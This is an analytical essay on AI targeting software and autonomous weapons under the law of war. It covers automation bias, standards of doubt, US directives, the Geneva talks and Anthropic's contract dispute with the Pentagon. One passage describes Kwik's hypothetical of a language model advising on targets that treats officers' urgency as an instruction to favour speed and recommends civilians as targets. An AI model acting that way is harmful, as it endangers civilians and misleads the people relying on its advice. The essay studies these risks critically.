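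The time saved has come partly from removing people. Manson told The Verge that the 18th Airborne Corps used to have humans at six key steps, including assessing the data. With Maven, it reduced these to two, deciding to act and acting. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision. Even if so, a person can make that decision without having seen any of the evidence. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that parts of the platform can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon.

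### What a person in the loop can add

Defenders of these systems often answer worries about machine error by pointing out that a person reviews the output and supplies the doubt that the software lacks. Sometimes this is true. Manson told Democracy Now! that experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket when early Maven algorithms could not. Suppose that software flags 100 men as armed and is wrong about 25. If a screener with a clear view catches 20 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects five of the 75 correct flags, 70 of the 75 flags she approves will be right, which raises precision from 75% to about 93%.

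If the reviewer is no better than the software at identifying threats, or has only two seconds for each man, the gain from her review largely disappears. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept" on every recommendation would have left precision at 75%. Holbrook's participants did worse than that, because bad advice led them to abandon their own correct judgements.

Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the software's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but reviewers who used to catch half the errors stop checking, about 5% of approved targets will be wrong both before and after the improvement.

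A reviewer is less able to judge what a man will do next. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, argue that commanders must still exercise judgement because some uncertainty about an enemy's moves cannot be removed. Human judgement won't remove it either, but a reviewer can recognise that nobody knows and decline to shoot on a guess, provided her superiors accept such refusals.

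The laboratory results give only a rough idea of how trained crews behave. The cadets' results suggest that soldiers who know the task make fewer errors than the public. Other differences suggest that crews could do worse than the experiments' participants. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's users see a box with a label already on it and may never form an independent view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, a method that reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This would take time, though, and armies buy Maven to save time.

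Real crews also get tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. Crews also work under orders, and Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even if no individual is biased.

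An army could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to their queue, with the weapons disconnected, and counting how many they reject. Maven's supporters told Manson that the system lets headquarters follow what operators do more closely than ever before. If so, the army should also be able to find out from its records how long each reviewer looked at a target before accepting it, and how often they rejected one.

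## What the law of war requires in case of doubt

When a reviewer is unsure about a target, the law of war requires her to try to remove the doubt and, if enough of it remains, to treat the person or building as civilian. These duties appear most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

### The treaty text

Article 48 contains the principle of distinction, under which the parties to a war must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) defines civilians as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to an organised armed group. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

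Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group are lawful targets. Schmitt and Schauss, like the US government, include almost every member. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes only those with a continuous combat function. On the ICRC's view, even software that identified every member correctly would flag cooks and bookkeepers who are not lawful targets.

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether the enemy is using an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, attackers must presume that it is not. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out that this presumption doesn't cover objects with mixed uses, such as communication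 facilities. Schmitt and Schauss think that doubt can rule out attacks on those too.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Wolf explains that "feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A soldier under fire may be able to check very little compared with staff who plan a strike weeks ahead.

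### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Customary international law, not the treaty, therefore governed the Minab strike and Israel's use of Lavender. This law consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as legally binding, and it also applies to states that have not joined a treaty.

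The principle of distinction is part of customary law, and Wolf thinks the duty to verify probably is too. The presumption of civilian status is more disputed. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated Article 50(1) as customary in 2004, but Nasu and Watts consider the question unsettled. They note that armies rarely disclose how they choose targets, let alone their legal reasons.

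From 2015, the US Department of Defense denied in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that people and objects are protected. It argued that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would tempt enemies to hide among civilians. The department reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless "the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. They may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. The department also added a section on how to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

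The change divided military lawyers. Michael Schmitt welcomed it in another Articles of War post, although he accepted that the word "presumption" might make soldiers too cautious. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called it a well-intended mistake. Nasu and Watts objected that the American presumption is broader than the treaty's. As they read the treaty, its presumption applies only when somebody has a doubt, whereas the revised manual makes civilian status the starting point for every target.

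The broader American version gives civilians better protection from software that doesn't show its uncertainty. An operator who sees only the word "rifle" may feel no doubt, so under the narrow reading the presumption never applies. Under the American version, she must at least ask what information indicates that the man is a fighter. But even this version would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab, because the target database indicated that it was a military site. Whether the analyst's unconnected note about the change counts as "available" information is arguable.

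### How much doubt is too much

A literal reading of Article 50(1) would forbid an attack if there were any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject this reading because states have never fought that way. The treaty's negotiators left the question open. They rejected an Australian proposal to protect a person until his status was "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British proposal to protect him until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

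Britain's military manual requires soldiers to give a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". It adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. A group of experts on air and missile warfare proposed asking instead whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back in the same circumstances. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal similarly asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information he had, that the target was a combatant.

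The two tests can give different results. Suppose a patrol can watch a man for another hour at no risk, and there is a 10% chance he is a farmer. A commander might not consider 10% substantial, but a reasonable attacker would wait, because waiting carries no risk. Article 57 leads to the same result as the second test, since an hour of watching is a feasible way to verify the target.

Under the ICRC's guidance, the amount of doubt that is acceptable also depends on circumstances, including the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to soldiers or civilians. The Intercept's *American drone assassinations may violate international law experts say* (2015) reports that the guidance extends the presumption of protection to doubt about what a civilian is doing. If soldiers see someone digging beside a road and cannot tell whether he is burying a bomb, they must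 presume that he is protected. There is broad agreement that, at a minimum, attacks cannot be based on mere speculation. Even the old American manual ruled out such attacks.

Governments can set stricter standards as a matter of policy. American rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one. A 2013 White House policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. Neither phrase corresponds to an agreed percentage. A government can also drop a policy standard without changing its legal duties.

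The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed a scale based on the American law of searches and seizures. Schmitt and Schauss summarise it as follows:

| Target | Standard by analogy |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used by civilians | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing proof |

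American courts usually take "preponderance" to mean more likely than not. On that reading, Corn's third standard could permit an attack on someone who has an almost even chance of being a harmless civilian.

### Schmitt and Schauss's formula

Schmitt and Schauss argue that attackers may accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable, and they do not set a fixed threshold. They consider an attack lawful if the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability.

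The probability of achieving the effect has three factors. The first is p, the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly. The second is k, the probability that the attack kills him. The third is n, which measures how closely his death is connected with the effect the attacker wants. Killing a leader whom the group will replace within a week, for example, may do little to disrupt it. Write V for the value of the effect and H for the value of the harm if the man is a civilian. The condition is then

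V × p × k × n > H × (1 − p) × k

Fighters and civilians are equally easy to kill, so k cancels out, and the rest rearranges to

p > H / (H + Vn)

If H is 20 and Vn is 1, the attacker must be more than 95% sure. This is the same cut-off that decision theory gives when a wrong strike counts 20 times as much as a missed threat. The required probability falls quickly for more valuable targets:

| Target (invented values, with H = 20) | Vn | Required probability |
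|---|---|---|
| Junior fighter | 1 | 95% |
| Commander whom the group can easily replace | 5 | 80% |
| Commander whom it cannot easily replace | 20 | 50% |
| Leader of the whole group | 80 | 20% |

In the last row, the attack would be lawful even if the man were four times as likely to be a civilian as to be the leader. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically, and say that nobody can quantify the value of an attack's effect. But they accept that a highly valuable target may justify a significant likelihood of misidentification, and the formula sets no minimum probability that the target has been correctly identified. It is hard to see how an army can "consider" a man a civilian, as Article 50(1) requires, while attacking him on a one-in-five chance that he is not.

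Schmitt and Schauss argue mainly by analogy with proportionality, the rule that the expected incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. That rule permits great harm when the advantage is great enough, but it concerns people near a military target. An army may not make a civilian the object of an attack, however much it would gain. Schmitt and Schauss can fairly reply that every attack on an uncertain target risks breaking this prohibition, so the law must tolerate some risk. But the treaty text doesn't show that the tolerable risk should grow with the target's value.

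### Haque's degrees of belief

According to Schmitt and Schauss, the legal scholar and philosopher Adil Haque holds that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to justify forming any belief instead of suspending judgement.

Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the danger of sparing the person falls. In one of Haque's examples, a soldier sees three armed men who pose no immediate threat. He should attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack a much larger number. Haque makes the standard rise steeply because he thinks that killing an innocent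 person is worse than sparing someone who may kill one.

A probability alone cannot show whether evidence meets Haque's reliability condition. If a classifier gives a shepherd's crook a 99.8% score for "rifle" but its training data contained no crooks, the score is high but the evidence is not reliable enough to justify believing that the object is a rifle. An army that adopted Haque's standard would need software that reports how unfamiliar an object is to the classifier, as well as its score.

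Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings outside concepts into the law. This is true of his moral theory, but Article 50(1) also treats the two kinds of mistake unequally, because it resolves doubt only in favour of civilian status. The two approaches give similar results for a junior fighter who poses no immediate danger, since both require a high degree of certainty. They differ most over valuable targets whose identity is doubtful.

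### Whether a score can meet the standard

Suppose a legal standard did correspond to a specific probability that a flagged person is a fighter. The next table gives the highest false alarm rate that would meet that standard for software with a 10% miss rate.

| Required precision | 2% of people are fighters | 50% of people are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.10% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.019% | 0.9% |

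For 99% of the people it flags to be fighters, the software could wrongly flag at most about one civilian in 5,400 in a district where one person in 50 is a fighter. At a front line where half the people are fighters, the limit would be one in 110. Whether a program meets "reasonable certainty" therefore depends on where an army uses it, so the army can't certify it for use everywhere.

A score must also be relevant to a person's legal status. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting* summarises an article in which the legal scholar Emelie Andersin argues that face recognition may help to confirm who someone is but cannot determine his legal status. A score for membership in an armed group is more relevant, but it depends on what the developers counted as membership.

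Finally, a person must make the judgement. Trumbull states in the Lieber Institute post that the duties in the law of war apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. In *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Articles of War, 2026), the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that deciding what to do in case of doubt requires an understanding of context that statistical software lacks.

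Neither argument prevents a commander from using a score as evidence. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and the possible alternative explanations. A score alone includes none of these. If testers have shown that a program reliably recognises tanks in similar terrain, its label may be nearly all a commander needs to attack a tank at the front. A label for a man in civilian clothes needs much more supporting evidence.

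### Ninety-five men in a hundred

Suppose an army knows from captured pay records that 95 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters and the other five are hired builders. One man walks out. He is dressed like the others, and the army knows nothing else about him, so the chance that he is a fighter is 95%. In a second case, an informant reports seeing a particular man on a raid, and 95% of the informant's earlier reports of this kind were correct.

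Many people would be more reluctant to shoot in the first case, although the probability is the same. One reason is that the pay records would be identical if this man were a builder, whereas the informant would probably not have reported seeing a builder on a raid. The evidence in the first case is merely statistical, because it concerns the group and doesn't distinguish this man from the others. In a related argument about AI, a commentary in Responsible Statecraft holds that an attacker must be able to state the facts behind his belief that a target is legitimate, and that a probability score does not supply them.

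Defenders of targeting software can reply that all intelligence is probabilistic. The informant's 95% comes from his record in other cases, and even someone in uniform is only very probably a soldier. Armies also relied on poor evidence before they had this software. In an investigation cited by Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined more than 100 coalition airstrikes from 2016 and 2017 in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five killed civilians, and that many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence.

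This reply shows that attackers cannot avoid statistics, but some statistical evidence is much more specific to the individual than other evidence. A score based on phone records falls between the pay records and the informant. It depends on the man's own calls and journeys, so it would change if he behaved differently. But the inference from those calls and journeys to membership relies on how other people behave. Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom the NSA's software ranked highly, travelled and made calls much as a courier would. An officer can ask an informant how close he stood and what he saw. She can examine a score in a similar way only if the software shows which features raised it and she has other evidence to compare them with.

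The duty to verify settles many of these cases without answering the philosophical question of whether statistics alone are enough to justify an attack. If the army can feasibly find out which men in the compound are builders, it must do so before it attacks, whether the chance of being right is 60% or 95%. The philosophical question matters only when no further check is feasible.

A low error rate across a list does not verify each person on it. An army that checks a sample of 300 names and finds 10% wrong, the rate reported for Lavender, has tested its method but verified at most 300 people. The result is a reason to doubt every name it hasn't checked. An error rate of 1% might make that doubt acceptable when nothing more can be done, but the army would still have to make any check it could.

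An army may legally treat all members of a group, or of its fighting wing, as targets without making a separate legal argument for each member. It still has to establish that a particular person belongs to the group.

### Verifying a recommended target

Wolf divides the use of a decision support system into stages, because a mistake at any of them can turn a civilian into a target. The examples and checks here are illustrations for a system that scores people:

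| Stage | Possible mistake | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which class of people the law allows the army to attack | Ministry employees count as fighters | Have lawyers approve the definition before training |
| Choose a method of classification | Software works from records that are too thin | Compare its errors with those of analysts on the same cases |
| Choose the features | Frequent moves also fit people fleeing bombardment | Test each feature on known civilians |
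| Classify each person | The software or the reviewer gets it wrong | Examine independent evidence about the person |
| Identify and locate the person | The phone now belongs to his son | Confirm who is there just before the attack |

Wolf argues that Article 57 applies to every stage. He points out that if it covered only the decision that a factory was a military objective, an army could make that decision carefully and then bomb the wrong factory from too high up. The Yugoslavia tribunal likewise held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. By that standard, the missing link between the Minab note and the target database looks like a failure of verification, even if no reviewer saw the note.

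Even if a person reviews every target, an army may need to test the features and definitions its targeting system uses months before any reviewer sees a name. Sowemimo (2026) proposes minimum protocols for human verification, but a reviewer who follows them cannot correct a definition that counts civilians as fighters.

Article 57 requires only feasible verification, so armies may weigh the military disadvantages of a check, as Wolf notes. The humanitarian benefit to weigh against them is the number of civilians the check would spare.

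Speed makes this weighing harder. Dorsey and Moffett say that states are turning to proportionality assessments and accepting some civilian harm instead of first taking the slower precautions that the law requires. If a commander could leave targets unchecked because his software recommends 1,000 an hour and his staff have no time, an army could reduce its legal duty by buying faster software. A more convincing reason is that the particular attack can't wait. That is probably true of a strike on a launcher that is about to fire, but usually not of a planned strike on a building that has stood in the same place for 20 years.

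### Doubt after launch

The duties fall on the people who launch an autonomous weapon, because the weapon itself cannot hold a reasonable belief. Trumbull explains that these people face two kinds of uncertainty. The weapon may misidentify a target, and nobody knows exactly when or where it will attack. A bridge that the enemy is using when the weapon takes off may no longer be a military objective a day later. Tanks are military by nature and unlikely to change status, but a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours may find one in an empty field or on a crowded street.

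Trumbull does not think this uncertainty makes such weapons unlawful in themselves. The law requires commanders to make a reasonable judgement based on the information they have or should have, and they can sometimes do this before launch. Limits on time and area help. A commander who sends a drone to a town with few armoured vehicles cannot reasonably rely on the precision it had at a front line full of them. The ICRC has proposed legal limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale such weapons may operate.

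Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the weapon has no radio link, no one can discover this after launch. The commander must then apply the presumption of civilian status beforehand, by using a weapon that holds fire when its score is too low or the object is too unfamiliar.

The Pentagon may come to rely more on such settings. Its revised targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

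Holding fire in case of doubt works only when the weapon can detect the doubt. If it classifies a school bus as an armoured vehicle with a score of 99%, it will not hold fire. If the commander expects school buses in the area and knows that the weapon misidentifies one in ten as an armoured vehicle, the doubt exists before launch, and she has to resolve it then.

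## Rules for building, testing and using these systems

The law of war sets out what commanders must do when they are in doubt about a target, but it doesn't require engineers to build software that reports doubt. Such a rule would have to come from a defence ministry's policy, a new treaty or a contract with the software's developer. It could require a system to measure its uncertainty, show it to somebody or act on it. It could apply to weapons alone or also to decision support systems.

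### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the directive sets out which weapons need an extra review before the department can develop them. It does not ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks.

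Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode would probably qualify for this exemption, although in 2003 Patriot batteries mistook aircraft for missiles and killed three airmen. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

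The testing duties apply to every weapon the directive covers. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, until there is "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected. An under secretary oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no figures for them. It doesn't require anyone to measure calibration or a false alarm rate.

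Its rules on displays are similarly general. Operators must receive "transparent feedback on system status", which could well mean only the weapon's mode. A screen showing "armed, tracking, four minutes of fuel" would seem to comply even if the operator never saw how uncertain the target's label was.

The directive's clause on stopping comes closest to requiring a weapon to act on its own uncertainty. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This should work well for a drone the wind has blown out of its search area. Doubt about a target's identity triggers the clause only if the limits include it, for instance by forbidding attacks on objects with a confidence score below 0.95. Even such a limit would not stop Trumbull's drone from diving into a school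 bus it had mislabelled with high confidence.

The tests are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Read literally, this definition leaves out many of the mistakes that targeting software causes. If software labels a man's hoe a rifle and an operator selects him for that reason, a missile that hits him has hit its intended target. The commanders who approved the Minab strike also intended to hit that building.

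The strongest clause on distribution shift requires the armed services to monitor whether a change in a weapon's design or surroundings calls for more tests. For example, an army that moved a recognition program from a desert to a snowy front would have to consider testing it again.

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems" or to unarmed drones. If the same classifier ran in a missile, on an unarmed surveillance drone and in an office where analysts check what it flags, the directive would cover only the missile, although the office might handle far more names. Tan notes that AI already advises on decisions made long before anyone aims a weapon, and says it is unclear where such uses would fall in the Pentagon's definitions.

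He also finds the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", unclear. It has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Even the more precise terms leave some cases unclear. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks. At 30 km/h a tank could have driven 10 km in that time, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres and could easily find somebody else's vehicles. The answer also affects whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous, and so whether it needs the senior review.

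### New orders and fewer staff

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by late November. The update is meant to take account of rapid advances in AI and respect the chain of command. Carahsoft, which sells software to the government, summarises the memorandum as also calling for reliable AI and rigorous testing throughout. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, says the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties.

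Other orders are mainly about speed. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

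Weighing the harm from delay is sensible, because drones can kill soldiers while officials complete a review. It is more worrying that the memo bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official may regard a retrained classifier as the same system, but retraining alone can greatly change accuracy on unfamiliar images, as Rainey and colleagues found with their radar networks.

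Two days after the drone memo, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its staff will design a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests, so the people who wanted a weapon quickly would also judge whether it worked.

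The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which officials revised in April, covers decision support. Under the new version, the armed forces should be careful not to rely too much on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. NDTV reports that the revision also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. The only public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the doctrine now requires staff to record or display a classifier's score.

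The department now has fewer people to carry out such instructions. Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one. Spending just five minutes on each of the 13,000 targets from the first weeks of the Iran war would have taken the full team 11 ten-hour days and the one remaining person 108.

### One review for a changing model

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews, and the article doesn't require it to publish them. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but a Defense Department directive also requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when the department modifies one.

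Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that lawyers disagree about whether these reviews must cover decision-support software. The answer depends on whether such software is a "means or method of warfare". A program that ranks names is like a map in that it harms nobody until a person acts on it. But an army that starts scoring a whole population has changed how it chooses whom to attack, which looks very much like adopting a new method of warfare. The case for review therefore seems much stronger for a system like Lavender than for a program that only shows where friendly units are.

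Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks that even a careful review will miss some faults because nobody can test every situation a system may encounter. In one of his hypothetical cases, reviewers check that a drone can recognise civilians in regional dress. Once in use, the drone misidentifies and kills several civilians because it sees a traditional pattern from a particular angle. In another, officers under pressure type urgent questions to a language model that advises on targets. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy and recommends civilians as targets, which its engineers had not known it could do.

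Some invented numbers show why a test can miss what a battlefield quickly reveals. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian in 5,000 for a fighter. If reviewers test it on 1,000 civilians, the chance that they see the fault at all is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Fifty such drones that each film 200 civilians a day will make about two of these mistakes a day, or 60 in a month.

Kwik proposes repeated assessment to catch such faults. An army would collect and analyse reports of failures, then use the results to update its reviews and its instructions to units in the field. In the drone case, several platoons have similar incidents. Each platoon might attribute its own to bad luck, but someone who saw all the reports would notice that the clothing was a common factor.

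How many people this saves depends on how often the army discovers that it has hit a civilian. If headquarters needs three reports before it recognises a pattern, the invented drones would do this much damage first:

| Share of mistakes the army discovers | Days until the third report, on average | Mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 3 |
| Half | 3 | 6 |
| One in ten | 15 | 30 |
| One in fifty | 75 | 150 |

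If the operation lasts a month, as in Kwik's case, an army that discovers one in 50 of its mistakes will probably make all 60 mistakes without learning that the drones have a fault. The proposal therefore needs people to investigate strikes, but the Pentagon has cut the civilian harm teams whose work includes this.

One can object that repeated assessment treats the first victims as test data. Kwik accepts that some early failures may be unavoidable, but he assumes that the army has already done all the legally required testing and checking. If it hasn't, a promise to learn from mistakes could become an excuse for fielding a system early. He presents the framework as best practice, not as a binding duty under present law. The legal argument is stronger once the reports have come in, because a commander who knows that a drone misreads local dress and sends it out unchanged has probably failed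 in her duty to verify targets.

### A tag on every piece of data

Reed, the Air Force officer, wants her uncertainty figures to become a military standard. Each figure would be a tag that follows the data into any later calculation. The standard would require all digital systems to measure and show their uncertainty, including decision-support systems and even the reader that a mechanic plugs into a fighter jet to look up fault codes.

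Commanders would then decide in advance what a machine may do at each level of certainty, which is a form of abstention with written cut-offs. Reed's example is software that matches sensor data to objects in space. If a match is more than 95% certain, the software updates the catalogue itself. Between 75% and 95%, it looks for a match in intercepted signals that is also more than 75% certain, or sends the case to a person.

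Her method comes from the science of measurement, where the uncertainty of a result y follows from the uncertainties of the inputs:

y ± u(y) = f(x₁ ± u₁, x₂ ± u₂, …, xₙ ± uₙ)

The usual way to combine independent, additive errors in a target's position is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, standard errors of 3 metres in the drone's position and 4 metres in the camera's aim give 5 metres in the target's position. A label such as "rifle" has no numerical scale, so its uncertainty has to be given as a probability, and combining probabilities requires knowing whether the sources are independent. Suppose two sources each identify an object with 85% certainty, starting from even odds. If they make mistakes independently, the combined certainty is about 97%, which is enough for the machine to act alone. If both repeat the same mistake, the certainty is still 85%,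 and the case should go to a person.

A standard could also require the number without ensuring that it is accurate. A contractor could comply by filling the tag with a softmax score. Reed calls for developers to repeatedly evaluate and improve the numbers, and the standard would have to specify how to do this, whether the numbers come from an ensemble, an evidential network or a conformal set. At a minimum, it should require testers to compare stated certainty with observed results in each kind of terrain. It should also allow the entry "no estimate", so that developers who know nothing about whether a man belongs to an armed group don't have to invent a figure.

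### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible text but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

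Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters). Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

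The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and urged states to act on the call for negotiations that 163 of them had backed at the General Assembly in October.

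At least 35 of those 163 states must be outside the convention, since it has only 128 parties. The 163 could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would remove the veto, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover every weapon that misidentifies targets, because a weapon can make errors at a predictable rate. Trumbull's drone, for example, mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles at a rate its testers know. The ban on targeting people would do more, because it would make it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon to decide whether someone is a fighter or a civilian.

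The law of war already applies to these weapons, as opponents of a treaty can point out, but it leaves each state to decide how much testing is enough and what a weapon should do when its target is unfamiliar. A treaty could settle some of these questions, but it would not cover most of the systems that have caused concern so far, because the talks are about weapons that attack without a person's approval. With Lavender, for example, both sides say a person approved each strike, even if the approval took 20 seconds.

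### Declarations and the European exemption

The voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it say they will test their systems rigorously and train users to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. It includes no commitment to have systems display their uncertainty, and no court can enforce it.

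The European Union has binding rules that come much closer to what targeting software would need. Its AI Act requires makers of high-risk civilian systems to state their accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company will have to tell customers how accurate its software is if it sorts job applications, but not if it sorts military targets. The exemption exists because the EU's member states keep control of their own defence policy, but their defence ministries could still demand the same information in their contracts.

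### Anthropic's contract terms

The Pentagon turned against Claude because Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and its own policies already set the limits, so a private supplier should not add others.

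The Pentagon has a good argument that the government, rather than its suppliers, should make such decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has much control over a company's terms of service. A supplier also can't see most of what a military customer does with its product, and the customer can switch to a competitor with looser terms. But the Pentagon's existing policy is weaker than this argument suggests, because officials can waive the directive's senior review, the president has ordered a rewrite, and outsiders can't check the reliability thresholds. A model's developers may also know more than the buyer about how it fails, and a supplier that believes its product is unfit for a purpose has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that use.

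The two sides may have meant different things by a "fully" autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't define the phrase, and a contract that uses it without a definition leaves open whether a weapon supervised by an operator is allowed. Tan sees the dispute as a reason for clearer definitions, because companies and the public need to understand what their positions would allow.

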